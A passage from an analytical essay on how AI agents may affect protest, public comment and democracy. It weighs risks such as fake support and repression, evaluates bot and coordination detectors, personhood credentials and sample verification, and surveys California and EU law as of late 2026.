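AI agents will probably increase protest, but mainly where people already have a serious grievance, as mobile phones did in Africa. The main uncertainty is the size of the effect, which may be small because the German protests of October 2026 suggest that organizing effort may no longer be what keeps most people at home. More protest does not in itself threaten democracy, and sometimes it counters such threats. The danger is speed, because a government with only two days to respond, as Oli's had, can hardly consult anyone,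 and a crowd without representatives cannot accept an offer.

### Policy distorted by fake support

Officials may adopt or drop a policy because they misjudge how many people want it. No published case proves that AI-generated support has caused this. The strongest candidate, the Southern California air board's vote, had too many other possible causes to count as proof.

The risk is greatest where few people normally take part, nobody checks who they are, and the decision is close. Nepal's Discord poll met the first two conditions on a matter of national importance. About 3,800 fake votes would have been enough for any other candidate to match Karki's total. No one is known to have tried, and the president and the army might have ignored a result they disliked. IntelEye struggled to get its bought accounts to work, which suggests that casting even this many fake votes would have taken some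 effort in 2025. Agents are likely to make it easier. Much depends on whether officials stop relying on volume before someone exploits it, which may differ between a national regulator and a town council.

Lazar and Cuéllar note that the advantages from political tools tend to even out, because whatever helps one side in one election is used by the other side in the next. This is more reassuring for elections, where ballots still settle the result, than for a council that receives fake letters from both sides and has no ballots to rely on.

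### Repression in the name of fighting fakes

A government can justify restricting real protest by citing fake accounts or foreign manipulation, without proving that the fakes matter or even exist. The evidence here is better, because governments already do this. Nepal did so when it blocked 26 apps, and police trainers make a similar claim when they describe protesters as foreign agents.

Such measures are easier to defend when fakes do exist. Nepal's human rights commission, which is not sympathetic to the government that fell, criticized the security agencies for not acting against accounts that called for violence. A narrow response, such as removing the fake police page, would have protected schoolchildren. But the officials who could have removed that page had just blocked almost every large platform in the country.

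This risk is likely to grow, since each exposed campaign gives governments another example to cite. How much difference it makes is uncertain. Rulers have always found pretexts, such as terrorism or foreign money, and one who wants to ban a march may do so with or without AI agents. The additional harm would occur mainly in democracies, where judges and voters expect a plausible reason. Lazar and Cuéllar recommend that democracies commit in advance to stronger legal limits on surveillance.

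### Loss of trust in public participation

People may stop taking part in public life, or stop believing those who do, because they cannot tell who is real. Lazar and Cuéllar expect that agents able to argue and cite sources will drive people away from public discussion online, since there is little point in debating with something that may be a machine. They also point out that manipulation does not have to succeed to create mistrust. Research has found that targeted political advertising changes few minds, yet many people believe that their opponents have been duped by an algorithm.

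Nepal is a counterexample, at least over six months. Its movement had fake accounts, AI images and a fake police page, yet hundreds of thousands of young people registered to vote afterwards. But their side had won, and people whose movement loses to opponents they believe were fake may react differently. Trust in open online forums will probably decline slowly, with less effect on voting and on groups whose members know one another. No study has yet separated the effect of AI from older reasons for distrust, such as polarization and corruption, so the size of the risk is unknown.

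### The case against alarm

In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They argued that false content was already plentiful and had limited influence because few people want it and few see it. Producing more of it, or making it better written and more personal, would therefore change little. Most of the fake campaigns that investigators have found since then had almost no readers, which is consistent with their argument. Lazar and Cuéllar, who share some of this skepticism, warn that researchers who study a new technology tend to exaggerate its role because they focus on the technology and neglect everything else happening in society.

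This argument is strongest against the idea that AI agents will change national opinion. It is weaker against concerns about fake letters to a small public body, because those only have to reach one inbox. It hardly applies to repression and mistrust, because a government can use the fear of fakes to justify repression, and the same fear can make citizens mistrustful, even if the fakes persuade nobody.

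### What democracies could gain

The clearest beneficiaries would be groups that have members but no staff. Lazar and Cuéllar imagine civil society organizations sending agents to represent a community in proceedings that it can't spare people to attend. They think this is feasible because many companies sell capable models and running them is getting cheaper, so a tenants' association doesn't need the best model to get useful help. A landlord can buy the same help but would gain less from it, because he already has lawyers. There is little evidence that such groups will benefit, though, and users of one petition site wrote better petitions without winning more often.

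Chenoweth claims that over the past century mass movements were the main way countries escaped authoritarian rule. If this is right, anything that helps such movements also helps countries resist democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders gradually dismantle the checks on their own power. Chenoweth's suggestions include mapping the financial interests behind a ruler, documenting abuses for later court cases, and finding allies while under attack.

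The most concrete example is from Russia, where in 2018 a group trained software on polling station video to recognize the normal movements of someone casting a ballot. The software flagged unusual movements, and people who checked those clips found hundreds of cases of ballot stuffing. No group of volunteers could have watched all the footage. Agents are well suited to this kind of work, which may matter more than producing extra leaflets because proof of a stolen election gives people a reason to protest. In Russia, though, exposing the fraud did not remove the people responsible.

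Lazar and Cuéllar also see a limit to what people should delegate to agents. Citizens who argue face to face may come to take each other's interests into account, which helps make a shared decision acceptable to those who lose. If an agent speaks for a tenant at every hearing, the council may learn what she wants, but she will not hear why her neighbor wants the opposite.

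## Ways to tell real participants from fake ones, and what they cost

A letter from a tenant's agent and a letter from one of the landlord's invented tenants can look exactly alike to the council. Its staff can look for signs that the senders are working together, ask for proof that each one is a person, or check with some of them afterwards. The council can also change how it decides, so that sending many fake letters gains nothing. All of these measures take money or reduce privacy, and honest participants often bear part of the burden.

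### Looking for coordination

A single post by a good language model contains few signs of its origin, so investigators look for accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how well this works when AI writes the posts. They collected about 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, many of which covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. Among these, they planted campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, which spread fictional claims and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. They therefore knew which channels were fake, something investigators on a real platform almost never know.

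Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a random fake channel as more suspicious than a random real one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector looks for | Score | Score after the operator adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 if each channel rewords the message |
| Posts at the same moment | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 if the posts are spread over six hours |
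| The same link | 1.00 | No use if the posts carry no link |
| Shared words and phrases | 0.86–0.93 | 0.74–0.80 if the claims contain no distinctive names |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 if each channel makes one vague claim a day |

An AI agent can easily reword posts, stagger them and leave out links. Comparing the meanings of posts held up far better than checking for matching wording, timing or links, even when half the fake channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But a score of 0.87 is still too low to act on, because real channels greatly outnumber fake ones. To catch eight of the ten fake channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also flagged 16.6 percent of the real ones, or about 32 of roughly 195.

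The false accusations fell unevenly across groups. In that campaign, the detector flagged 30 percent of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, but only 2 percent of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some of these groups are too small for exact comparisons. The likely reason is that channels relaying the same agencies or state outlets repeat one another. Protesters who copy out the same call to march also repeat one another. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) makes the same point about memes and viral hashtags, which align people's attention without a deliberate plan.

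AI could also make real people harder to distinguish from fakes. Antonakaki and Ioannidis simulated the Telegram network with a language model running the ordinary channels as well as the campaign's. The ordinary channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones, by the detector's measure, and no detector could pick out the campaign. If honest organizers all write with the same few models, real discussion could also become more uniform.

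Other detectors have better published scores. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports a peak accuracy of 98.46 percent at spotting single AI-driven accounts. For detecting coordinated attacks, Ding and Han (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media*, report an F1 score of 87.3 percent, which combines the share of fakes a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. But *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that benchmark scores are often inflated because researchers pick the comparison accounts at random, and that detectors often fail as bots change. It recommends testing detectors on events that happened after those in their training data, and against real people who post as often as bots do.

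Even a detector with 98.46 percent accuracy would wrongly flag many real accounts. *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a California bill on bots by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites Meta's estimate that about 3 percent of its accounts were fake in late 2024. At that rate, 100,000 accounts would include 3,000 fakes. If the detector erred equally often on real and fake accounts, it would catch 2,954 of the fakes and wrongly flag 1,494 real accounts, so about a third of the accounts it flagged would be real.

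Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to keep adapting. Since detection cannot stop every campaign, they want it to make campaigns more expensive. They propose that platforms run detectors continuously, submit them to public audits and disclose when they flag an account, so that its owner can object. They also suggest an optional filter that lets users hide posts likely to come from a swarm, but warn that a swarm could file false reports against its opponents. Appeals may also take too long to help an organizer whose account is removed two days before a march.

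### Proving that an account belongs to one person

A personhood credential is a digital token that proves its holder is a distinct human without revealing the holder's identity. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and others set out the idea in a 2024 paper. A typical design has four steps.

1. A person shows an issuer, such as a government office, that she is human and does not already have a credential.
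2. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it digitally without seeing it.
3. When a website asks for proof, her phone proves mathematically that it holds a signed number, without revealing the number or the signature.
4. The phone also sends a pseudonym that it calculates from the secret number and the website's name.

The calculation in the last step is

pseudonym = H(secret number, website)

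where H is a function that always gives the same output for the same inputs and that nobody can run backwards. If she opens a second account on the same site, it produces the same pseudonym and the site can refuse it. Her pseudonyms on two different sites have nothing visible in common. A city council could therefore accept one letter per person without learning anybody's name.

The mathematics behind credentials cannot stop people from lending or selling them. In 2023, news outlets reported that buyers in China were paying for credentials from Worldcoin, a project that registers people by scanning their irises. Expiry dates make selling harder, because the seller has to return to the issuer each time a credential expires. A seller also loses the ability to comment on any site where the buyer uses her credential, but this won't deter someone who never meant to comment.

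Having to rent credentials would still make large campaigns expensive. In 2017, broadband companies paid about 50 cents each for 8.5 million fake comments. If renting a credential cost $10, those comments would have cost $85 million and required 8.5 million people willing to rent out their credentials. But 200 letters to the city council would cost the landlord only $2,000, and the rent rise is worth $300,000 a year to him. Credentials would therefore protect a national consultation much better than a local one. A council would also need to know that the holders live in the city, which a basic credential does not show.

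Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but not a complete solution. Millions of people online lack identity documents, biometric checks carry privacy risks, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. They suggest periodic re-verification and symbolic subscription fees, though even a small fee is a greater burden for an unemployed tenant than for a company maintaining a thousand accounts.

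### Confirming a sample of senders

A public body can also ask some of the supposed senders whether they wrote. The Southern California air agency tried this with 172 people and got five replies, three of them denials. The number of replies it needed to estimate the share of unauthorized emails follows from a standard formula:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

Here n is the number of replies, p is the true share of unauthorized emails, E is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. Since the agency doesn't know p, it should assume 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 97 replies after rounding up. The last column of the table assumes that people reply at the rate they did to the air agency, about once for every 34 emails.

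| Margin of error | Replies needed | Emails to send |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 25 | 860 |
| 10 points | 97 | 3,300 |
| 5 points | 385 | 13,200 |

The number of replies needed hardly depends on how many emails were sent, so 385 would be enough for 20,000 emails or 20 million. With only five replies, the margin of error would be about 44 percentage points in either direction, too wide to rule out much.

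Emailing more senders would not correct the bias, because people who never wrote are more likely to reply. Suppose that 4,000 of the 20,000 emails were unauthorized and that the agency writes to every sender. If 6 percent of the people whose names were misused reply, and 2 percent of the genuine senders do, the agency gets 240 denials and 320 confirmations. It would conclude that 43 percent of the emails were unauthorized, when the true figure is 20 percent.

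The agency would learn more by following up with a small random sample by phone and letter. If 150 of the 172 people had answered and 30 had denied writing, between 17 and 30 percent of the 172 emails would be unauthorized, depending on the other 22. With only five answers, the share could be anywhere from 2 to 99 percent. An agency that only wants to confirm that unauthorized emails are rare needs fewer than 150 answers. If it asks 60 random senders and all 60 confirm, it can be 95 percent sure that fewer than 5 percent of the emails are unauthorized.

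Asking people to confirm their participation works against borrowed names but much less well against invented people, because whoever invented them also controls their inboxes. An AI agent could answer every query within minutes and raise the confirmation rate. Checking names against an address register would catch the invented people, but would also exclude tenants who are missing from the register.

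The air agency has considered requiring human verification for every submission, according to Planning Magazine. Planners the magazine interviewed prefer lighter checks, such as asking for a ZIP code or a commenter's stake in the issue, because people who fear a data leak may not comment at all. But software can fill in a ZIP code, so asking for one stops only careless fakers.

### Weighing arguments and choosing whom to ask

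If a council judges letters by their arguments, as US federal agencies are supposed to, a thousand copies of one point count once, and a landlord who sends them gains nothing from the extra copies. Staff must read or sort the letters, though a language model can group those that make the same point. Agents could respond by inventing hundreds of different, plausible objections. An agency that must answer every significant point could then be delayed for months, which may be all an opponent wants.

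Weighing arguments also favors people who argue well, and it ignores how many people are affected, which sometimes matters. A council deciding on a rent cap, for example, needs to know how many tenants cannot afford the increase. It could find out with a random survey, and the landlord could not add himself to the sample.

Randomly selected panels extend this to decisions that need discussion. Organizers invite people at random addresses, then draw a panel from those who accept so that it matches the population in age, sex, region and similar traits. The members hear evidence, question experts and vote on recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 randomly chosen members, recommended allowing abortion, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year.

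An influence campaign cannot fill a panel like this with fake participants, but it can still reach the members through the news and social media. Panels are slow and expensive. France's 150-member climate convention of 2019–2020 cost more than €5 million. Most people decline the invitation, and those who accept may have more free time or interest in politics than the rest. The organizers also choose the question, so a movement that wants to raise a subject the government would prefer to ignore still needs a crowd.

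### The law in December 2026

California's 2018 bot disclosure law prohibits people from using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable. The law does not apply to a swarm of bots that tells tenants their neighbors have abandoned a rent strike, because the swarm is neither selling something nor influencing a vote in an election. Assembly Bill 410 would have required all bots to identify themselves before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked. A committee held it back on August 29, 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), and it never became law.

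The emails to the air board led to a law, Senate Bill 1159, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may comment, speak at meetings or request records under seven state transparency and planning laws. It also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person took part. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they take part about as often as a person ordinarily would. The law has no urgency clause, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

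The new prohibition may not cover the case that inspired it. If CiviClick's clients sent prepared messages from people who had agreed to them, nobody faked anyone's participation. If somebody used residents' names without permission but did not use AI, the prohibition does not apply either, and the agency never established that AI wrote the emails. The prohibition also has no penalty of its own.

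Agencies will also have trouble enforcing the law. It lets them use the verification tools that AI companies must provide under a companion law signed the same day. But the text of the companion law, published by CalMatters (2026), requires those tools to check only images, video and audio, so they need not check emails.

Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) quotes Oakland Privacy's objection that officials could not reliably tell human comments from AI ones without invading commenters' privacy, since California's open meeting law lets people speak under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could ignore an inconvenient records request by claiming an AI wrote it. The committee partly addressed these objections by adding the protection for people who use AI. It also conceded that the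 bill's effect was unclear, because no agency had been treating AI systems as people.

In the European Union, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that build chatbots and agents must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate, though systems already on the market before August had until December 2, 2026, to add them. Organizations that use AI must label deepfakes and AI-written text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

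The labeling duty does not cover text that a person has properly reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for, or people who use AI in a personal capacity. Fake accounts that talk with people seem to fall under the duty to disclose, since the Irish law firm William Fry lists bots on social networks among the Commission's examples. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, written before the rules applied, found it unclear whether the rules cover an agent's actions, such as likes and shares. The Commission now says the disclosure duty applies only to a genuine two-way exchange, which suggests that an account that only likes posts is exempt. Even where the rules apply, an operator who runs an open model on his own computer and hides his identity is unlikely to label anything.

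The United States has no comprehensive federal law against such campaigns. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* describes a Justice Department task force set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, and lists bot disclosure laws among its possible targets. Any federal rule would also have to respect the First Amendment, which strongly protects anonymous political speech.

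### An observatory for influence campaigns

Most of what the public knows about AI-driven campaigns comes from the companies whose products the campaigns used. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, nongovernmental organizations and international institutions that would collect evidence in a common format. It would combine limited, privacy-protecting data from platforms with reports from journalists, civil society groups and whistleblowers. Outside researchers could analyze the data in a secure setting. An impartial body would investigate serious cross-border cases and publish findings that national regulators could rely on when imposing penalties.

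Such a body could also clear people of false accusations. When O'Leary blamed China for the protests in Utah, the groups he accused had to rely on reporters and lawyers to refute him. An observatory with access to platform data might have reported within weeks which accounts were foreign and how few people they had reached.

The proposal does not say who would pay for the network, which would depend on companies for most of its data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data, but no American law does. A government that wanted to discredit a movement would have a reason to influence the investigators, so their independence would matter as much as their data.

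### Dissidents and willing messengers

Checks that keep fake crowds out can expose the people who most need to hide. If X had required real names in 2022, Li Ying could hardly have published footage of China's protests without putting his sources and himself in greater danger. Personhood credentials reduce this risk because the website never receives a name, but a government that issues them can refuse them to its critics. Police who seize an unlocked phone could also find more than if its owner had used throwaway accounts, because the credential's secret number would let them calculate her pseudonym on any site and connect her to everything she has posted there.

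The danger is smaller if each public body checks its own commenters than if platforms check everyone. A council can verify that a tenant lives in the city and then publish her letter without her name, which protects her from her landlord as long as the council keeps its records safe. Schroeder and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, verified but anonymous posting, for platforms, where the same rule would apply to a tenant in California and a dissident in Iran.

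Real people who knowingly post centrally written messages, the practice called cyborg propaganda, pass nearly all of these tests.

| Remedy | Invented senders | Real people posting a central text |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting coordination | Finds loud campaigns, misses quiet ones | May flag them, along with honest campaigns |
| Personhood credentials | Blocks them unless the operator rents credentials | Accepts them |
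| Confirming a sample | Misses them if the operator answers the queries | They confirm that they agreed |
| AI disclosure laws | Prohibits some of them, if anyone finds the operator | Mostly exempts them |
| Weighing arguments | Repetition gains nothing | Repetition gains nothing |
| Random panels | Cannot be drawn | No more likely to be drawn than anyone else |

*Puppets or partners?* proposes the most direct remedy, having organizers disclose who issues the instructions and who pays. But a general disclosure rule would give an authoritarian government a list of organizers, and even in a democracy it could expose tenants to retaliation from a landlord. Requiring disclosure only above a spending threshold would limit the harm. A company that pays a consultant to deliver 20,000 emails would have to report it, while an association that spends $100 on an AI agent would not. The threshold would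 have to count more than software spending, since cheap agents could otherwise keep a large campaign below it.
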